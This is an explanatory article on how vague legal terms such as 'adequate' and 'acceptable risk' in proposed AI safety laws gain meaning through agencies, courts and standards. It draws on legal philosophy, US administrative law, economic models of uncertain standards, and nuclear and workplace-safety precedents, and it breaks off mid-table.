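# Adequacy and acceptable risk as legal standards for AI: predictability, agency discretion, licensed auditors and premarket approval

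## What open-textured legal terms are and who decides what they mean

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly deal with the *safety framework*, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Some laws require only that a developer publish this document and follow it. More demanding proposals require the framework to be "adequate", or require the *residual risk* (the risk that remains after safeguards) to be "acceptable". The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, is one such proposal. It would have the Commerce Department license private bodies to make the judgment.

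Such a law sets no numerical threshold for what a developer must build. If a developer's filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with making a biological weapon, the word "adequate" does not settle whether that is enough, whether the law requires 99.9 percent, or whether a filter is the wrong safeguard altogether.

These terms are vague partly because of the kind of law they appear in. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes the field as risk regulation, in which lawmakers accept a technology and some of its risks in exchange for its benefits, and often put an expert agency in charge. Unlike a ban, a law that permits a risky activity needs a measure of acceptable risk, and the legislators who write it may not know enough to supply one.

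### Open texture

Legal philosophers call a word such as "adequate" an *open-textured term* because it has clear cases at its core and disputed cases at its edge. The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory, and his fullest account is *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A car is clearly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars share only some of its features, and no settled usage determines whether the rule covers them. The official in charge has to judge whether the new case resembles the clear one closely enough in the relevant respects, and that judgment is in effect a choice.

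Hart gave two reasons why careful drafting can reduce such doubts but not remove them. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. A council that bans cars, for example, has put quiet ahead of motoring but has not yet weighed quiet against children's toys. A legislature could fix the meaning of its words in advance, but Hart objected that it would then be settling unknown cases "in the dark". AI models gain new abilities within months, so a legislature that regulates them soon faces both problems.

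The American legal scholar Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. He gave the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that a rule against vehicles in the park was about memorials. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller concluded that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. The dispute matters less for "adequate" than for "vehicle", because nobody can apply "adequate" without asking what the thing must be adequate for.

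Vague terms still have some clear cases. Hart's example was a law that requires a utility to charge a "fair rate". An extortionate rate would clearly be unfair. Similarly, a safety framework that consists only of a title page is clearly inadequate. Real disputes are about cases between such extremes.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, such as a speed limit, which fixes in advance what the law requires, from a *standard*, such as "drive safely", which leaves part of that decision to whoever applies it. The difference is one of degree, since even a rule may use a word like "vehicle", whose meaning is unclear in some cases.

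Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used both methods to identify powerful AI models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two methods. The order's broad definition covered models that perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its interim definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But computing power is only a proxy for a model's abilities, which are a proxy for risk, and better algorithms may produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The broad definition would still cover that model, provided someone recognised the danger.

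A legislature that chooses a standard must also choose when firms learn what it requires. Hart described an industry that must provide "safe systems" of work. An agency studies the industry and issues regulations defining what counts as safe, and firms face penalties only after it has done so. Hart thought the agency's answer would be a reasonable compromise between competing interests, not a uniquely correct one. Under negligence law, by contrast, everyone must take reasonable care and judge for themselves what that requires, and they may learn that they judged wrongly only when a court rules after an accident. Precedents gradually fill in the standard, but the defendants in those cases were judged without that guidance.

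### Meaning, facts and decision-makers

A developer can be unsure what "adequate" means, what the facts about its model are, or who will decide, and each uncertainty needs a different remedy.

Even when everyone agrees on the evidence, the meaning of a term like "adequate" remains uncertain, though a definition would help. The word might mean as good as competitors' practice, good enough to keep the chance of a catastrophe below some figure, or as good as current technology allows.

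A definition would do little to establish whether a particular model complies. If Congress capped the chance of catastrophe at one in a million per year, a developer might have no test that could show whether its model met the limit. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), a regulation is vague when nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, not merely when that fact is hard to prove.

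The third uncertainty is who will apply the term. The same test results might satisfy an agency's engineers but not a judge or an outside auditor. Officials also change. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that protected the independence of regulatory agencies, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. Where a term depends on an agency's judgment, its meaning may now change more easily with an election.

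### How a vague term gains content in US law

Congress can define a term in the statute itself or expressly authorise an agency to define it. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the responsible administrator declares to be one.

The agency can then make rules, ordinarily by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final text that binds firms. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates from several agencies of six months to more than four years per rule, with an internal average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. An agency may skip the comment stage for good cause, such as an urgent threat to national security. It may also adopt a *technical standard*, a document in which a standards body sets out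 methods or requirements, but only in a specified version. If the standards body revises the document, the agency must act again to adopt the new version. Congress can avoid this delay by writing the statute to cover future versions, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia.

An agency can issue guidance faster than a rule because it can publish its understanding of a term without the full rulemaking procedure. Guidance informs firms but does not bind them as a rule does. The agency also decides individual cases, such as whether to grant a licence or impose a fine, and firms use those decisions to help predict later ones.

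Broadcasting law shows how much these later steps can change a word's meaning. A federal statute forbids "indecent" language on the air, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces it. In 2001 the FCC issued guidance that listed three factors, one of them whether the material dwelt on or repeated sexual content. The FCC tended not to treat brief remarks as indecent. In 2004, in a decision about a swear word at the Golden Globe Awards, it reversed earlier rulings and held that a single use could be indecent, although Congress had not changed the statute.

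When an agency's decision is challenged, courts decide for themselves what the statute means, but they review the agency's policy choices under the *arbitrary-and-capricious* standard. They check whether the decision was reasoned and lawful, not whether they would have made the same one. The FCC's new policy on swearing survived this test in 2009. An agency that changes course must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it need not prove that the new reasons are better than the old. A developer that disagrees with an agency about adequate safeguards therefore has to show a defect in the agency's reasoning or a breach of the law, not just that its own view is wiser.

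### Loper Bright and delegated discretion

Between 1984 and 2024, agencies had more power to decide what ambiguous statutes meant. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency in charge, even if the court thought another reading was better. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently or if it rests on technical facts, but they are not bound by it.

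The best reading may still be that Congress gave the agency a choice. The Supreme Court described statutes that expressly let an agency define a term, let it fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In such cases judges determine the limits of the agency's power and check that it reasoned properly within them. The *Chevron* dispute was over whether "stationary source" meant a single smokestack or a whole plant, and a judge can decide which of those readings is better. The word "reasonable" does not present two distinct readings to choose between. "Adequate" looks much more like "reasonable", so an agency that administers an adequacy requirement has a good argument that Congress left the choice to it. If no agency administers the requirement, the courts must apply the word themselves.

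Early results suggest the classification matters. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counted how often judges accepted the agency's reading in 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent governed | 5 | 5 |
| The term was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
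| The term gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

Agencies won 57 percent of all cases, compared with more than 70 percent in studies of the *Chevron* period. They won 89 percent of the cases about discretion, but there were only 18 of these, and judges who already favour an agency's position may be more willing to find that Congress left the matter to the agency.

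Later decisions have tightened the limits somewhat. In *Rutherford v. United States*, a 6–3 ruling of May 2026, the Court considered a statute that required the Sentencing Commission to describe "extraordinary and compelling" reasons for reducing a prison sentence. The Commission had allowed judges, in some cases, to count later changes in sentencing law that Congress had not made retroactive. The majority rejected this, writing that the Commission's interpretation "must land within the statutory goalposts" (quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court's Opinion in Rutherford*, 2026). The dissenters would have asked only whether the Commission had acted unreasonably. So even when a statute expressly gives an agency the power to define a term, a court can overturn the agency's definition if it goes beyond the statute's limits.

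Enforcement suits carry a similar risk. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), as National Review reported, the Court held that a district court in such a suit must ordinarily decide for itself whether the agency read the statute correctly. Old rules are also less secure. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) lists *Corner Post* (2024) among the major recent changes because it reworked the time limit for challenging rules. That limit now runs from the date a rule injures the challenger, so a company founded long after a rule was issued can still challenge it.

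It remains unsettled whether courts may defer to an agency when it applies a statute to undisputed facts, as it does when it calls a particular safety framework inadequate. The petition in *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* raised this question, but the Court gave no general answer. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, the Court vacated the judgment on June 8, 2026, and sent the case back after the government's lawyer conceded an error.

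### Constitutional limits

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may give an agency discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle". This means that Congress has made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the FCC to collect "sufficient" money from telephone carriers to subsidise service for groups including poor and rural customers. The challengers argued that the law needed a numerical cap or rate.

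The Court disagreed, 6–3. It understood "sufficient" to mean adequate or necessary, and held that the word sets both a floor and a ceiling, much as it had read "requisite" in *Whitman v. American Trucking*, an air-quality case. But the ceiling has force only if the statute also specifies a purpose. Congress had done so by identifying who should benefit and which services qualified. An AI statute can probably require "adequate" safeguards without giving a number if it likewise identifies the harms they must prevent. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power reaches the whole economy. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch questioned whether the intelligible-principle test works at all, according to SCOTUSblog, but only two other justices joined him.

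The same ruling bears on private auditors. The Court allowed a private company to help the FCC calculate the carriers' payments because the company was subordinate to the FCC, which could revise its figures and had the final say. A private body that governed others without such supervision would be unlawful.

The other limit is *fair notice*. Due process forbids the government from punishing conduct if a person of ordinary intelligence could not have known that the law prohibited it. The FCC violated this principle when it applied its 2004 policy to programmes from 2002 and 2003. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in total, for about seven seconds of nudity. The government defended the fines by citing a 1960 statement that televised nudity might raise a serious question. The Supreme Court found that isolated remark too ambiguous to support them, and noted that the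 FCC had previously excused 30 seconds of similar footage as "very brief".

The Court set the orders aside but left the word "indecent" in place and allowed the FCC to revise its policy for later broadcasts. Courts demand particular clarity when a law restricts speech, but the Court added that such an abrupt change would have failed even if speech had not been involved. A developer could invoke the doctrine if an agency fined it under a new, unannounced interpretation of "adequate". A developer that had ignored published guidance would have a much weaker case.

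### The European Union

In the EU, the European Commission, standards bodies and courts share the work of deciding what these terms mean. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how the Commission can also designate a model for these duties by decision and amend the threshold as technology changes. For other terms, the Commission publishes guidelines that explain its reading but do not bind the courts. Technical standards can carry more legal weight. Once the EU has officially cited a standard, authorities presume that a product meeting it satisfies the matching legal requirement, though they can rebut this *presumption of conformity*. The Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides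 what the Act means, usually after a national court refers a question to it.

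## How an uncertain standard changes what a firm does

A developer has to choose its safeguards before anyone decides what "adequate" means. Economists who study law have worked out how this order affects spending on safety, and when it is better for lawmakers to define the term in advance.

### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this in advance when writing a rule, but a standard leaves it to a court or agency later, so each firm first has to predict what the law requires, often with paid advice. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply.

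Whether a rule or a standard is better depends largely on how often the same situation recurs. Suppose that a rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard, but saves firms and officials $100,000 each time they apply it. The rule pays for itself after 50 uses. Millions of drivers rely on the same speed limit, so the savings easily exceed the cost of setting it. A rule for a situation that arises only twice would probably cost more than it saves.

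Kaplow also separated the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule may be crude or elaborate, and a court applying a standard may weigh many facts or only a few. If a rule covers harmless conduct, it may be too simple, and a lawmaker could correct that at some expense by adding detail instead of switching to a standard.

On this reasoning, different parts of an AI law need different treatment. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each new model may need different safeguards, so a detailed rule about safeguards might apply only a handful of times before it became obsolete. But questions such as what information a developer must report come up in much the same form for every model, so a rule can settle them with little effort.

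### Too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) that uncertainty about a standard can lead firms to take either too much care or too little. They had discussed the legal applications in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

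In their model, uncertainty has two opposing effects on a firm's incentive to take care. A careless firm may escape liability because the regulator turns out to be lenient, which weakens the incentive. But each extra bit of care also raises the firm's chance of paying nothing, which strengthens it.

A simple example shows how either effect can outweigh the other. Suppose a developer can buy care, such as additional testing, at $1 million a unit. A regulator later decides how many units were adequate, and the developer pays a penalty, L, if it bought fewer.

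If everyone knows that the regulator will require 10 units, the developer can buy them for $10 million or buy nothing and pay L. Buying nine units would be pointless because the penalty would be the same. The developer therefore buys 10 units whenever L is more than $10 million, whether L is $11 million or $20 million.

Now suppose that the regulator's reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8 to 12 units. The average is still 10. A developer that buys x units, where x is between 8 and 12, pays the penalty only if the reading turns out to be higher than x. The chance of that is (12 − x)/4, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is:

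x + L × (12 − x)/4

Within this range, each extra unit costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a penalty by 25 percentage points. That lowers the expected penalty by $5 million if L is $20 million and by $2.75 million if L is $11 million, so in both cases a developer that has bought eight units should continue to 12. Below eight units the penalty is certain, so a developer that does not intend to go beyond eight should buy nothing.

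| Units of care | Chance of penalty | Expected cost if L = $20m | Expected cost if L = $11m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $20m | $11m |
| 8 | 100% | $28m | $19m |
| 10 | 50% | $20m | $15.5m |
| 11 | 25% | $16m | $13.75m |
| 12 | 0% | $12m | $12m |

The developer facing a $20 million penalty buys 12 units, two more than the average reading of the standard requires. The developer facing an $11 million penalty buys none, because paying the penalty is $1 million cheaper than ensuring compliance. Without the uncertainty, both would have bought 10.

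More uncertainty can lead a developer that would have taken excessive care to take none. In this example, a developer facing a $15 million penalty would buy 12 units. If the standard could be read as requiring anywhere from 4 to 16 units, being sure of complying would cost $16 million, more than the penalty, so the same developer would buy nothing.

These results assume that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average cost, and that it knows how likely each reading is. They also assume that the regulator always investigates and measures care correctly, that the penalty is the same for small and large shortfalls, and that the developer loses nothing else by breaking the law or causing an accident. If the regulator investigated only half the time, a $20 million penalty would cost $10 million on average, and the developer would buy no care. If a violation also cost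 the developer $2 million in lost business, a developer facing an $11 million penalty would buy 12 units. The jump between buying nothing and buying 12 units also depends on all readings being equally likely. If most readings were close to 10, a developer might buy fewer than 12 units.

The assumption about probabilities is the hardest to accept for AI. A developer subject to a new adequacy requirement has no earlier cases to study, unlike a railway deciding how much to spend on preventing sparks, which is one of Calfee and Craswell's examples.

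A firm's response also depends on how the fine is calculated. Calfee and Craswell found that firms take too little care, never too much, if the fine starts at zero and covers only the extra harm caused by the shortfall. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so a safety margin is not worth buying. In the example, a fine of $1 million per missing unit would never lead a developer to buy more than eight units. A fine of $2 million per missing unit would lead it to buy exactly 10, because at that point another unit costs $1 million and has an even chance of saving $2 million. But where even a slight violation brings a large penalty, raising the penalty may lead firms to spend still more on care that was already excessive.

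Uncertainty also affects how much firms gain or lose. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, pointed out that regulators with limited resources often pursue the worst violations. A firm then gets no reward for far exceeding the requirement, but suffers more if it falls far short. They explained that this is why large, well-advised companies sometimes accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones.

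Baker and Raskolnikov found an exception that bears on premarket approval, under which a firm may not sell a product until an agency has cleared it. In their analysis, greater legal uncertainty benefits risk-neutral firms that act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. A likely reason is that such a firm can profit from an unexpectedly favourable reading of the law and avoids a penalty if the reading is unfavourable. It may still lose what it spent on the product, which could be a great deal for an AI model.

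### Arguments for vague terms in AI law

The most common argument for principles over rules is that technology changes faster than law. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrasted the principle that AI systems "should be safe and secure" with a rule requiring developers to train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers. Developers would have to keep using that method under the rule even after researchers found a better one, while the principle would let them switch and give them a reason to look for better methods.

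Firms can also satisfy a precise rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. An AI developer could similarly tune a model to pass whichever test a regulation named. That conduct would be harder to defend under a requirement that the model actually be safe.

A third argument is that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and have full access to their own models. A regulator with less information may choose the wrong safeguard if it has to write a detailed rule, whereas a standard requires the developer to find a suitable one. But developers do not bear all the harm their models might cause, so they may choose whichever safeguard is cheapest. Vague terms therefore work best when somebody outside the company can examine its choices.

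### Arguments against

A vague term gives officials room to treat similar firms differently. They may do so for good reasons, such as a firm's record of compliance, or out of favouritism, and outsiders may struggle to tell which. Firms also cannot plan for a requirement they cannot foresee. Park (2024), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, criticised the EU AI Act partly for offering too little detail and foreseeability to deal with risks in very different fields.

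Uncertainty may hurt smaller firms most. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argued that legal review and documentation are largely fixed costs, which a small firm must spread over fewer sales. Their organisation receives some of its funding from companies with a stake in such questions, but the point about fixed costs is sound. It is also compatible with Baker and Raskolnikov's finding that large companies want clarity, since a large company may dislike uncertainty and still cope with it better than its rivals. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, warned that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral and are often really arguments about who should gain.

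Good lawyers may also weaken the standard. According to *Probabilistic Compliance* in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, but the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. The regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by reminding firms that it remains ambiguous.

The last objection is delay. US law allows limited exemptions from vehicle standards if a vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets them. General Motors applied for such an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. Fruits and colleagues report that the agency spent 15 months on the petition before seeking public comment, and still had not decided when the company withdrew it in 2020. The agency also had to assess an unfamiliar technology, so vague wording may not have been the main cause of the delay. Ariel Stern's study of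 medical devices likewise found that the first device of a new type took longer to approve than later ones.

Fruits and colleagues considered it premature for Congress to replace vague terms with detailed AI rules. They preferred to rely on existing laws, such as the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Those words are also vague, but the enforcing agency and the courts have applied them for decades.

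### Moving from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues proposed that lawmakers start with broad principles and make them more specific as knowledge improves. Their principles are close to what lawyers call standards. They recommended deciding separately for each requirement how detailed it should be and whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. Relevant factors include how well the risk is understood, whether people know what conduct would reduce it, and how often the requirement will need revision.

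One proposal would initially give companies building the most advanced models a duty such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent experts would watch closely how companies interpreted it and would have powers to obtain information and correct bad practices. Meanwhile, governments would hire enough specialists to make these judgments themselves. Some duties, such as reporting specified information about a model, could be rules from the start.

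This advice depends on seven stated assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
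- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The fifth and sixth assumptions are in tension. If regulators know too little to specify a good safeguard, they may also know too little to recognise one. Schuett and colleagues replied that judging a practice is much easier than designing it, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. This is plausible when a developer presents a clear argument backed by tests that others can repeat, but less so when the regulator depends on the developer to say which tests matter.

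Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption about incentives does not clearly favour either approach. Companies that put profit first may interpret a principle too generously or exploit gaps in a rule. The last assumption requires developers to be few and wealthy, so it would fail if a law also covered small companies. Schuett and colleagues also accepted that a more rule-based approach might be better if adequate safeguards already existed and lawmakers could describe them, if researchers outside the companies could improve safeguards equally well, or if legal certainty were a central aim.

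### Ways to restore predictability

A legislature can keep a word like "adequate" and still help firms predict how officials will apply it.

A *safe harbour* is a promise to treat a firm as compliant if it takes specified steps. If the regulator in the earlier example promised to accept 10 units of care, the developers facing penalties of $11 million and $20 million would both buy 10. If it cautiously promised to accept no less than 12, the developer facing the $11 million penalty would still buy none. A safe harbour also removes the legal incentive to do more, even if a developer discovers that the specified steps are insufficient. The EU's presumption of conformity is a weaker version, because authorities can rebut it.

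Guidance can narrow the range of likely readings without fixing a single answer. If it convinced both developers that the reading would fall between 9.5 and 10.5 units, each would buy 10.5. Even Fruits and colleagues, who opposed new AI-specific discrimination laws, wanted guidance on which testing and documentation officials would consider adequate under existing discrimination laws. Guidance helps less if each new administration rewrites it. Muchmore thought a steady, moderate level of uncertainty was probably better than large swings between certainty and uncertainty.

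Published decisions that explain the agency's reasons particularly help newcomers, who lack the private knowledge that established companies gain from repeated dealings with officials. But the agency would have to keep some of its reasoning about AI safeguards secret, because a full account of why a safeguard failed could help an attacker.

Advance consultation lets a firm obtain the regulator's view before it commits money. If the developer facing a $20 million penalty could learn the regulator's exact reading of the standard beforehand, it would spend $10 million on average instead of $12 million, so it would pay up to $2 million for the answer. The Food and Drug Administration offers something similar for medical software that uses AI. Fruits and colleagues described how a manufacturer can specify in advance which updates it plans and how it will test them.

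Numerical thresholds appear to offer the most certainty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

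AI developers cannot yet estimate risk reliably enough for such limits, and a strict limit might tempt them to produce artificially low figures. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but somebody must still judge how much risk each ability creates and which safeguards would reduce it enough.

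## How US nuclear, workplace and air-quality law gave content to "adequate" and "significant"

Federal agencies have made such judgments for decades under statutes just as vague as proposed AI laws. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 calls for standards that make work "safe or healthful", and the Clean Air Act, which Congress rewrote the same year, calls for pollution limits with "an adequate margin of safety". Numbers eventually emerged under all three statutes, but they serve different purposes.

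### Nuclear power

Congress never defined "adequate protection", leaving the Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to work out what it meant in practice. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for quantifying the safety of the standard American reactor type until October 1975. Before then, engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each one, and required several layers of protection. Regulators licensed plants without knowing how much residual risk they were accepting.

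Utilities still faced uncertainty after getting a licence, because the regulator could order changes to a finished plant, a practice known as *backfitting*. A 1970 rule allowed backfits that gave "substantial, additional protection", and critics attacked it from both sides. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, found that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have reduced safety. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that NRC staff disagreed about what a backfit was. Utilities believed that to get approval they had to address concerns raised by individual offices, even though the agency had not analysed the costs and benefits of doing so.

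In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule under which it would generally order a backfit only if the change substantially improved safety and the improvement justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never let the NRC consider cost in such decisions. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) but still struck down the rule. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it on every plant, regardless of cost. The NRC may also order improvements beyond that level and may weigh costs against benefits when it does. The rule was unlawful because the NRC planned to consider cost whenever it revised its view of what was adequate.

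The court reasoned that the Act's safety requirement mentioned only health and safety, and that Congress knew how to call for cost-benefit analysis when it wanted one. It also cited a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court let a company start building a reactor before the regulator had found that the plant would be safe to operate. The company built at its own risk, and the regulator could not count the money spent as a reason to grant an operating licence. The regulator had ruled in 1973 that a plant "is no safer because it is needed".

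Judge Williams agreed that the NRC had to reconsider the rule but thought the court had decided more than it needed to, since the NRC did not claim the right to consider cost in setting the adequate level. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that it would kill more people than an expensive safety measure could save. In that case, he wrote, the cost should affect what counted as adequate.

The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988, which survived a further court challenge, according to the NRC's backfitting guidelines. The current text, *Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a documented analysis before most backfits and ordinarily lets a utility choose among ways to reach adequate protection. But the NRC need not justify the cost when it acts to ensure adequate protection or when it is "defining or redefining" what is adequate. The rule does not define "adequate" either.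 A utility can therefore predict fairly well how the NRC will treat a modest improvement, but not easily when the agency will decide that existing safeguards are no longer enough. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an event that knocked out power to every reactor on a site. It classed the measure as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

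### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC took much longer to say how much risk it was aiming for. In 1973 the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's expert advisory committee urged it to adopt numerical goals, and in 1980 the committee proposed a set for discussion. For each type of risk, the committee suggested an upper limit and a lower level to aim for. It also proposed requiring further safety measures if they cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death they averted, or $5 million for each early death.

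The NRC adopted its final goals in 1986, 32 years after Congress passed the Act. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their cancer risk from all other causes. Americans' annual risk of death was then roughly 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer, so the goals come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

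These figures do not define adequate protection. An NRC staff paper explains that the policy was not a regulation, although it shaped the agency's guidelines for analysing backfits. Engineers also use a simpler target of fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* says operators must demonstrate that they meet this target, which overstates its legal force for existing plants. The goals help the NRC decide which improvements beyond the legal minimum are worth making, but the minimum itself still depends on the agency's rules and its engineers' judgment.

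### The nuclear reforms of 2024–2026

Recent reforms have put pressure on the NRC to license reactors faster but have left "adequate protection" in the Atomic Energy Act. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to say in its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In its old statement, the NRC promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The new one omits that phrase and refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*).

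President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, restrict design changes during construction, and adopt specific, data-based risk thresholds where feasible. These instructions could make licensing more predictable. The order also directed the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power in licensing. That is hard to reconcile with the 1987 decision if those benefits affect what counts as adequate.

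The order applies only as far as existing law allows. The D.C. Circuit interpreted the Act itself to decide the role of cost, without deferring to the NRC, so its holding does not depend on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned. The NRC probably cannot change that interpretation without Congress or the courts, although a future court might agree with Judge Williams that the 1987 panel said more than it needed to.

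In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal would keep existing dose limits, according to Nuclear News's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The agency said it wanted to reduce "subjectivity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’*. Operators could more easily tell whether they complied, but those already below the limit would lose a legal reason to make further cheap reductions.

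The executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for final rules. The first major change to the reactor regulations became final in late October, as gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. The change lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised, but the NRC still evaluates safety itself.

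### Workplaces and "significant risk"

In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless somebody proved otherwise. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible. It did not estimate how many deaths this would prevent. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision.

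Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that before OSHA tightens a limit, it must show that a workplace poses a "significant risk" and that the new limit would reduce that risk. He derived this test from the word "safe", reasoning that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some danger. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit relied on the same passage to explain that adequate protection from nuclear power did not mean zero risk. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the benzene limit, but he did so because he thought Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power.

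Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see significant risk if regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to set the threshold. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

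OSHA has since used one in 1,000 as a benchmark. It regards a risk as significant if it estimates that a substance would cause at least one additional death among 1,000 workers who breathed it throughout a 45-year working life. In 1987 it adopted the benzene limit that the Court had struck down, this time with estimates of the deaths involved. OSHA's figures for three substances show how it has used the benchmark.

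| Substance and year of new limit | Change in limit | Deaths per 1,000 at old limit | Deaths per 1,000 at new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1986 | 2 to 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre | 64 | 6.7 |
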